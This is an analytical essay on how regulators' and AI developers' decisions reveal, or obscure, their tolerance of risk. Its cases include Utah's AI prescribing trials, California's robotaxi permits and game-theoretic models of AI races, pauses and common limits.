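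Utah does not necessarily accept a 3% error rate. Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL, in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. If the software had made no errors in 10,000 similar cases, the upper limit on its error rate would have been 0.03% before the first patient enrolled. Most errors would also do little harm, since the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. And officials can end the trial at any time, so even a regulator with a low risk tolerance might approve it to learn from the results.

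### Stricter standards for riskier drugs

Utah also sets pass marks. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, software like Nolla's must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time before a company can apply for looser supervision. It must also never miss a "hard stop", such as a pregnancy, that should send the patient to a human. In a test of 100 cases, software with a true disagreement rate of 8% would still reach 95% agreement about once in six attempts.

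The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy demands more of Legion Health, whose software renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs. It requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. If every disagreement were a harmful error, the release rule would give a ratio of loss to benefit for each pass mark.

| Trial | Agreement required | Implied loss from an error, relative to the benefit of a correct prescription |
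|---|---|---|
| Acne treatments | 95% | 19 times |
| Psychiatric renewals, first 250 requests | 98% | 49 times |
| Psychiatric renewals, next 1,000 requests | 99% | 99 times |

One office, working under one law, has assigned numbers to different dangers, and their order makes sense. The office says it becomes less willing to test a product as the possible harm grows and becomes harder to undo. No AI developer has published anything as useful for inferring its own risk tolerance.

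The ratios are less reliable, because many disagreements are not errors. In an earlier trial, software from the company Doctronic renewed prescriptions for nearly 200 common drugs. Physicians agreed with 91% of its decisions, and with 97% after a second physician had reviewed the cases, according to ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* The second review thus removed two-thirds of the apparent errors, and the software would meet a 95% standard only by the second count. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* adds that none of the reported disagreements posed more than a "minor-to-moderate" risk. An analyst who counted every disagreement as a harmful error would therefore make Utah look more tolerant of risk than it is.

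Officials also changed the standard during that trial. The original agreement with Doctronic listed agreement with physicians as a metric but set no pass mark, and a physician had to approve renewals in advance only for the first 250 patients. The office later required 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs before that group could advance. If a group made up a fifth of the original 250, physicians would have seen only 50 cases from it, and even a perfect record could not have ruled out an error rate as high as 5.8%. With 250 cases, that figure falls to 1.2%. The office may have become more cautious, or it may have realised that a good record with one kind of drug is weak evidence about another.

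### A robotaxi permit, granted and then restricted

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides where driverless cars may operate. In November 2025 it approved a wider area for the robotaxi company Waymo, according to a Waymo letter to another state regulator. On 11 November 2026 it banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that three of the cars had driven into an active construction zone six days earlier. The DMV called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said nobody was hurt in the construction zones and no vehicles collided.

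Accident statistics would not have predicted the ban. An analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling. Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Anyone who relied only on such figures, as Starr did for other hazards, would think the DMV had become less tolerant of risk.

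More likely, officials had raised their estimate of one particular risk. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo had paused freeway rides in the spring and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June because of the same problem. The November incidents showed that its fixes had not worked.

Officials have to rely on near misses like these because deaths are too rare to show how safe the cars are. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. By the calculation used for Utah, a company would need about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars were no deadlier. When the California Assembly Transportation Committee reviewed the industry, Waymo had driven 61.5 million miles since 2023.

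The DMV let Waymo continue on city streets. If the stakes were the same in both places, the DMV tolerated more risk than it saw on the streets but less than it saw on the freeways. But the stakes probably differed, because passengers choose to ride, while construction workers face the danger and get nothing in return. Publicity may also have influenced the decision, since a video of a Waymo car trying to pass police vehicles had spread widely.

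A regulator's trust in a company can also affect its decisions. In October 2023 the DMV suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV pulls permits for Cruise's driverless cars over safety concerns* (2023), the agency said Cruise had at first shown investigators only the part of the video before the dragging. Cruise denied withholding any footage. A regulator that thinks a company has hidden evidence should raise its estimate of every risk it had judged from that company's data. It could then suspend the permit even if its risk tolerance hadn't changed.

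### Whose tolerance is it?

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board signed a letter urging the state to suspend the Doctronic trial immediately. They argued that every renewal needs clinical judgement and complained that the state had told them about the trial only after it started. The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), because a physician was still reviewing every renewal.

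The board and the AI office were judging the same trial. They may have disagreed about its danger, or about its benefits, since the board exists to protect the public while the AI office must also encourage innovation. The trial continued because the board could only advise. "Utah's risk tolerance" was in practice that of the officials with the power to decide, not that of the state's doctors.

Like a committee's, a government's apparent tolerance also depends on how it combines its officials' decisions. If two officials must both approve a product, the more cautious one sets the limit, but if the product is legal unless both agree to ban it, the more tolerant one does.

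A robotaxi company in California needs permission from the DMV to drive and from the Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers, so either agency can block a paid service. The commission approved a large expansion for Cruise, but the DMV suspended the company's permits less than three months later. New laws usually need approval from both a legislature and a governor or president, so either can block a new restriction. California's legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. Governments can therefore look cautious when they decide on permits and bold when they fail to legislate, even if the officials involved have similar views.

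Elections can also change a government's apparent tolerance suddenly. If 52 members of a legislature would accept a 10% risk and 48 would accept only 1%, a simple majority vote will permit a product with a 5% risk. If three of the 52 then lose their seats to more cautious candidates, the legislature will ban the same product. Its apparent tolerance has fallen by a factor of ten, although no member has changed their mind and nobody has learned anything new about the product.

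The US government also changed its AI policy, but in the opposite direction. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The evidence about AI was the same as the day before. An analyst who combined decisions from both presidencies would estimate an average risk tolerance that neither president held.

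Changes of tone within one presidency are harder to interpret. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported that Trump had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". In early November, Reuters reported that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that he had told foreign leaders the United States opposed any robust regulation. New evidence that autumn, including OpenAI's second pause and the model it dropped, cannot easily explain shifts in both directions. Trump was also speaking to different audiences. An agency that follows the president's statements might approve a model one month and refuse a similar one the next, even if its staff judged the danger to be the same both times.

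## How competition changes what a decision reveals

A developer may accept a risk that it would refuse if nobody else were building AI. Starting with a decision-maker without rivals helps show how much difference competition makes.

### A planner without rivals

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks under what conditions we should continue or stop the rapid progress of AI. He imagines a social planner who chooses for everyone. AI would make people much richer, but it might drive them extinct.

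The extinction risk that a planner should accept depends sharply on γ, the measure of risk aversion. Suppose that a year of life at today's living standards is worth six times what a person consumes in a year, and that extinction is worth zero. If AI multiplied everyone's consumption by k, the utility gain would be G = (k^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ), or ln k when γ = 1. The planner should then accept a one-off extinction risk of up to G / (6 + G).

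| γ | If people become 10 times richer | 100 times richer | Richer without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 94% | 100% |
| 1 | 28% | 43% | 100% |
| 2 | 13.0% | 14.2% | 14.3% |
| 3 | 7.6% | 7.7% | 7.7% |

When γ is above 1, the total gain from extra consumption has a ceiling, so even unlimited wealth can't justify a much larger risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar result for an extinction risk that builds up as consumption grows. The planner tolerates very little risk when γ is above 1, however much AI speeds up growth, but tolerates much more when γ is 1 or below, where the amount depends more on growth.

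Longer lives affect how much risk is acceptable differently from greater wealth. If AI doubled everyone's remaining years and left consumption unchanged, a planner who considered only people alive today would accept a risk of up to 50%, regardless of the planner's risk aversion, γ. A developer who mainly hopes to cure diseases could therefore be very averse to risk and still accept a large risk.

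### Why a cautious developer may release

Two developers each have a model that terrorists could use to cause a catastrophe, and the terrorists need only one. Both developers put the probability of a catastrophe at 8% if one or both models are released and at zero if neither is. If there is no catastrophe, a developer that releases alone gains 1, while two that release together gain 0.5 each. If there is a catastrophe, each developer loses 19, whoever released the model. Each developer tolerates a probability of catastrophe of up to 5%, so without a rival it would not release. The table gives the expected value of each choice.

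| | The rival holds back | The rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Release | −0.60 | −1.06 |
| Hold back | 0 | −1.52 |

If the rival holds back, the developer's release would make a safe situation dangerous, so the developer holds back too. But if the rival releases, the developer adds no risk by releasing as well, and it gains half the market, so it releases. The rival reasons the same way, so both may hold back or both may release, although each would prefer that both held back.

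This cautious developer will release if it thinks its rival is more than 57% likely to release. A reckless developer that counted the catastrophe as a loss of only 4, and so had a tolerance of 20%, would release whatever it expected its rival to do. An observer who saw both release at an 8% risk could not tell them apart, and would wrongly conclude that the cautious developer tolerates more than 8%. Competition therefore adds what the developer expected its rivals to do as a fourth unknown, alongside belief, stakes and risk attitude.

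*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) analyses a similar choice for two countries, which can either pause or race towards superintelligence at a 15% risk of catastrophe. It calls situations like the one in the table, where both sides prefer a joint pause but each fears being exploited, "Trust". If the countries fear defeat more than catastrophe, the only stable outcome is that both race, and this is most likely when they are nearly level.

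Roussel and colleagues also describe cases in which the country that is ahead pauses and the one behind races. In the model, both count a catastrophe as equally bad, but the country that is behind can win only by cutting corners. An observer might wrongly conclude from its racing that it is more tolerant of risk.

### How a lead affects the danger

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the best-known model of an AI race in 2016. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, but more safety slows the team down. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 minus the team's safety level.

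Suppose each team thinks that a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster. The leading team is ahead by d and chooses safety level s. The second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − d. If s is greater than d, this is worth trying, because even a small chance of winning safely is better than losing. The leader must therefore limit its safety level to d to stay ahead.

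The leader accepts an 80% risk of disaster with a lead of 0.2, a 40% risk with a lead of 0.6, and no risk with a lead of 1. Its values don't change, so an analyst who ignored the lead would infer three different risk tolerances. The leader's choice also depends on hostility between the teams. If each team thought a rival's safe victory was half as good as its own, the leader could choose twice as much safety for the same lead.

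In this model, a disaster is no worse than total defeat. Roussel and colleagues allow it to be worse, which is why the rivals in their model sometimes pause.

### The most optimistic developer decides

An observer can misjudge developers' risk tolerance even when the developers have identical goals and no wish to beat each other. When any one of several people can take an action that affects everyone, the person who most underestimates the harm is the most likely to act. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in 2016 as the unilateralist's curse.

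Suppose five developers could each release the same kind of model, and each would tolerate a risk of up to 5%. They estimate the risk at 4%, 7%, 8%, 9% and 12%. The first developer, whose estimate is below 5%, releases its model and exposes the world to the danger. An analyst who knew only that the typical estimate was 8% would conclude that the industry tolerates more than 8%, although every developer's limit is 5%.

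The problem grows with the number of developers. If the true risk is 8% and each developer has a 20% chance of estimating it at less than 5%, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five will release. With ten developers, the chance is 89%.

A developer can correct for this by treating its rivals' restraint as evidence that its own estimate is too low. But the rivals may have held back for other reasons, such as an unfinished product.

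### Gan's hurdle

Companies also choose how fast to develop AI. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three companies during a "takeoff period", which begins with an AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. Safety research always gets 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers.

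Going more slowly gives safety research more time, but it also means spending more months exposed to each level of danger. Gan calls the net reduction in hazard from one more month of delay "the value of a month". The hurdle is the reduction that makes a company accept that month. With N companies, it is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ (kappa) says how strongly an early arrival affects the chance of winning a commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With N = 3, r = 0.25% and π = 0.5, the hurdle has three parts.

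| Part | Why it discourages delay | Size, per month |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting, r | The company wants its profits sooner | 0.25% |
| Shared hazard, (N − 1)r | A catastrophe would ruin all three companies, but each counts only its own loss | 0.50% |
| Contest, κ(N − 1)π | A delay improves the rivals' chances of winning the prize | 7.5% |

If a rule slowed every company equally, only the first part would apply. Each company's loss would count toward the total, but no company would fall behind the others.

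Gan derives κ from an assumption about how companies behave, not from market data. He assumes that racing companies spend half of their computing power on capability research, and calculates that the value of a month at that pace is 8.3%. The hurdle must also be 8.3%, or the companies would choose a different pace. Discounting and the shared hazard account for only 0.75%. Gan attributes the rest to the contest, which gives a κ of 0.075. With that κ, a company one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three are level.

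The contest's share of the hurdle therefore covers everything the other parts can't explain, including any error about what the companies believe. Gan's companies think that developing AI at full speed carries a 75% probability of catastrophe. Suppose they thought the hazard was one-eleventh as large, which corresponds to a probability of about 11.8%. A month would then seem to be worth only 0.75%, and they would choose the same pace without a contest.

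For the same reason, Gan finds that no value of κ fits the assumed pace if the full-speed probability is below about 11.8%. Below that, discounting and the shared hazard would already push the companies past 50%. He notes that median probabilities in surveys of AI researchers are 5% to 10%, although those figures do not assume a full-speed takeoff. If executives privately believe something similar, the contest may not be needed to explain their pace.

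### Results of the race

The table gives the main results when the full-speed probability is 75%.

| | Computing power for capability research | Length of the takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, if speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

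The companies have the same goals and beliefs in every row, but the risk is 75% when they race and would be 6% under a rule that bound all of them and maximised their joint payoff. The racing hurdle is 33 times as high as the common rule's. An analyst who saw the companies racing might conclude that they tolerate a 75% risk, when their behaviour is largely the effect of incentives.

With a full-speed probability of 25%, the racing hurdle is only 6.9 times as high, and the common rule cuts the probability of catastrophe to 3.8%. Removing the contest closes 69% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, compared with 91% when the full-speed probability is 75%. These shares are smaller if Gan removes the shared hazard first, because the effects of the contest and the hazard multiply each other. Averaged over both orders, the shares are 44% in the 25% case and 65% in the 75% case.

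These figures describe a scenario, and Gan says they are not estimates of any company's capabilities or of the risk of catastrophe. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan assumed the 50% research share, the size of the prize and the discount rate. If the full-speed takeoff lasted less than about 13 months, no κ would fit the assumed pace.

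The model also makes the strong assumption that each company counts only the loss of its own business in a catastrophe, and not the deaths of outsiders. If one company alone slowed to the common rule's pace, its rivals would slow from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%. By Gan's formulas, the company would still rather race, because it would give up nearly all of its chance at the prize by slowing down. But it would prefer to slow down if it counted the harm to outsiders as more than about 60% of what its business is worth without the prize.

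In this scenario, competition explains a company's pace only if the company cares very little about anyone else. Many people would call that a high tolerance for risk. The excuse that others will build AI anyway is also incomplete, because one company's restraint lowers the risk by 18 percentage points.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and give a board committee oversight of the results.

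Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because it leaves each company free to choose its pace. The audits could still reduce the danger by increasing safety work. If every company raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. It would not fall further, because the companies would use some of the extra safety to go faster, raising their research share from 50% to 75%. With the same amount of safety work, a common rule on pace would cut the probability to 4.1%.

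Signing Trump's "super intelligence" accord reveals little about a company's risk tolerance, because a reckless company could sign it about as easily as a cautious one. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, but it is not legally enforceable.

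### Telling incentive from tolerance

A developer that races only because of its rivals should slow down as its lead grows, while one with a high risk tolerance has less reason to. This slowdown would be easy to see in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, where the leader's safety rises in step with its lead. In Gan's contest, the incentive to race falls more gradually. When the companies are level, arriving a month earlier is worth 2.5% to each of them because it improves their odds of winning the prize. It is worth 2.1% to a company one year ahead of both rivals and 1.3% to a company two years ahead. A developer with a year's lead could therefore still be racing because of the contest.

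Foreign rivals are a weaker reason to refuse a short delay. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that has halted, because most of its initial progress comes from copying the leader. If this assumption is roughly right, a leader six months ahead would keep its lead through a three-month delay. A developer that refused such a delay would need another reason, such as domestic competition or confidence that its models were safe.

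Developers' attitudes to limits that would bind all of them, such as a joint pause, may be better evidence of their risk tolerance. A developer that opposed such a limit could not cite the fear of falling behind, so it would have to think that the risk was acceptable or that the limit was badly designed. But support may be insincere. Suppose a developer would lose 10 units of value if governments adopted a limit, and would gain 1 unit by endorsing it and looking responsible. The developer expects to gain from endorsing the limit whenever it thinks the chance of adoption is below 10%.

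A developer that publicly chose between specific caps on risk would reveal more about its risk tolerance than one that merely supported going slower. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) discusses an AI Futures Project proposal to cap the existential risk from each company at, for example, 1% a month. Three companies at that limit for 18 months would create a combined risk of about 42%. A cap of 0.1% a month would reduce this to about 5%.

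Responses to a rival's pause are harder to interpret. In the example with two developers, a cautious one would hold back if it trusted its rival to do the same. But in Gan's main scenario, a small slowdown by one company gives the others no reason to change their pace, so a developer that carries on while a rival pauses may be no more tolerant of risk. Joining the pause would be better evidence of caution, unless the developer had planned to stop anyway. The pause would also have to be long enough to affect the race, and the two-week pause OpenAI announced in August probably was not.

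### The calls for common limits

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should improve their models more slowly (Amodei, 2026). He proposed that companies admit embedded outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek a global agreement. He wrote that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

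Anthropic committed to taking only one step on its own, admitting the evaluators, which does not itself slow research. We would expect this from a developer that feels pushed by its rivals. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he agreed on the need to pace the frontier, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also promised to admit evaluators. Elon Musk replied "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that he outlined no policy.

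In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further and proposed legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement. A law would restrict Anthropic too, so this is stronger evidence than a call for voluntary restraint. But Amodei also called a pause infeasible and undesirable, and the common rule in Gan's scenario is close to a pause because it allows only 0.06% of computing power to go to capability research. His preference for pacing over pausing does not show whether he thinks the danger is much smaller than 75%, counts benefits to patients that Gan leaves out, or tolerates more risk than the common rule would allow.

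Amodei also says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for its mission. If so, competition does not fully control its decisions. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, but says that at other times it doesn't. He also argues that Anthropic's attempt to lead by example encourages others to race towards superintelligence. If he is right, a developer that treats its rivals' pace as fixed will underestimate how much danger it adds.

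On 22 November OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he suggested that developers not cross a limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Altman endorsed the idea. OpenAI also published its own perplexity figures, although Pachocki acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of its position. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, regards publishing the figures as a real sacrifice by OpenAI, which makes the proposal more credible than a statement alone.

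Sceptics have good reasons for doubt. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki set no first limit or date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) says the proposal does not specify the milestone or who would verify it. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares when Amodei published his first essay. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers saw the essay as marketing for the offering, while others thought pacing was nowhere near enough.

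Common limits could also protect whoever is ahead. If every company had to stop at the same level of capability, the leaders would lose some future progress, but newcomers might never get the chance to overtake them. Alberto reports that China's *Global Times* made a similar accusation about the United States. He also reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, so executives could endorse binding limits without expecting to face them soon. But companies that want to coordinate may be unable to do so alone. Amodei says some forms of coordination are legally challenging and need government support.

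The calls are therefore better evidence that developers feel pressure from rivals than that they have a low tolerance for risk. Support for a specific limit would reveal more about their risk tolerance. Pachocki links OpenAI's recent mathematical breakthroughs to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, where lower is better, and he expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. If OpenAI backed a law that stopped every company at 0.72 until monitoring improved, it would be offering to give up models it expects to build, whereas a limit of 0.60 would let it build those models before it had to stop.
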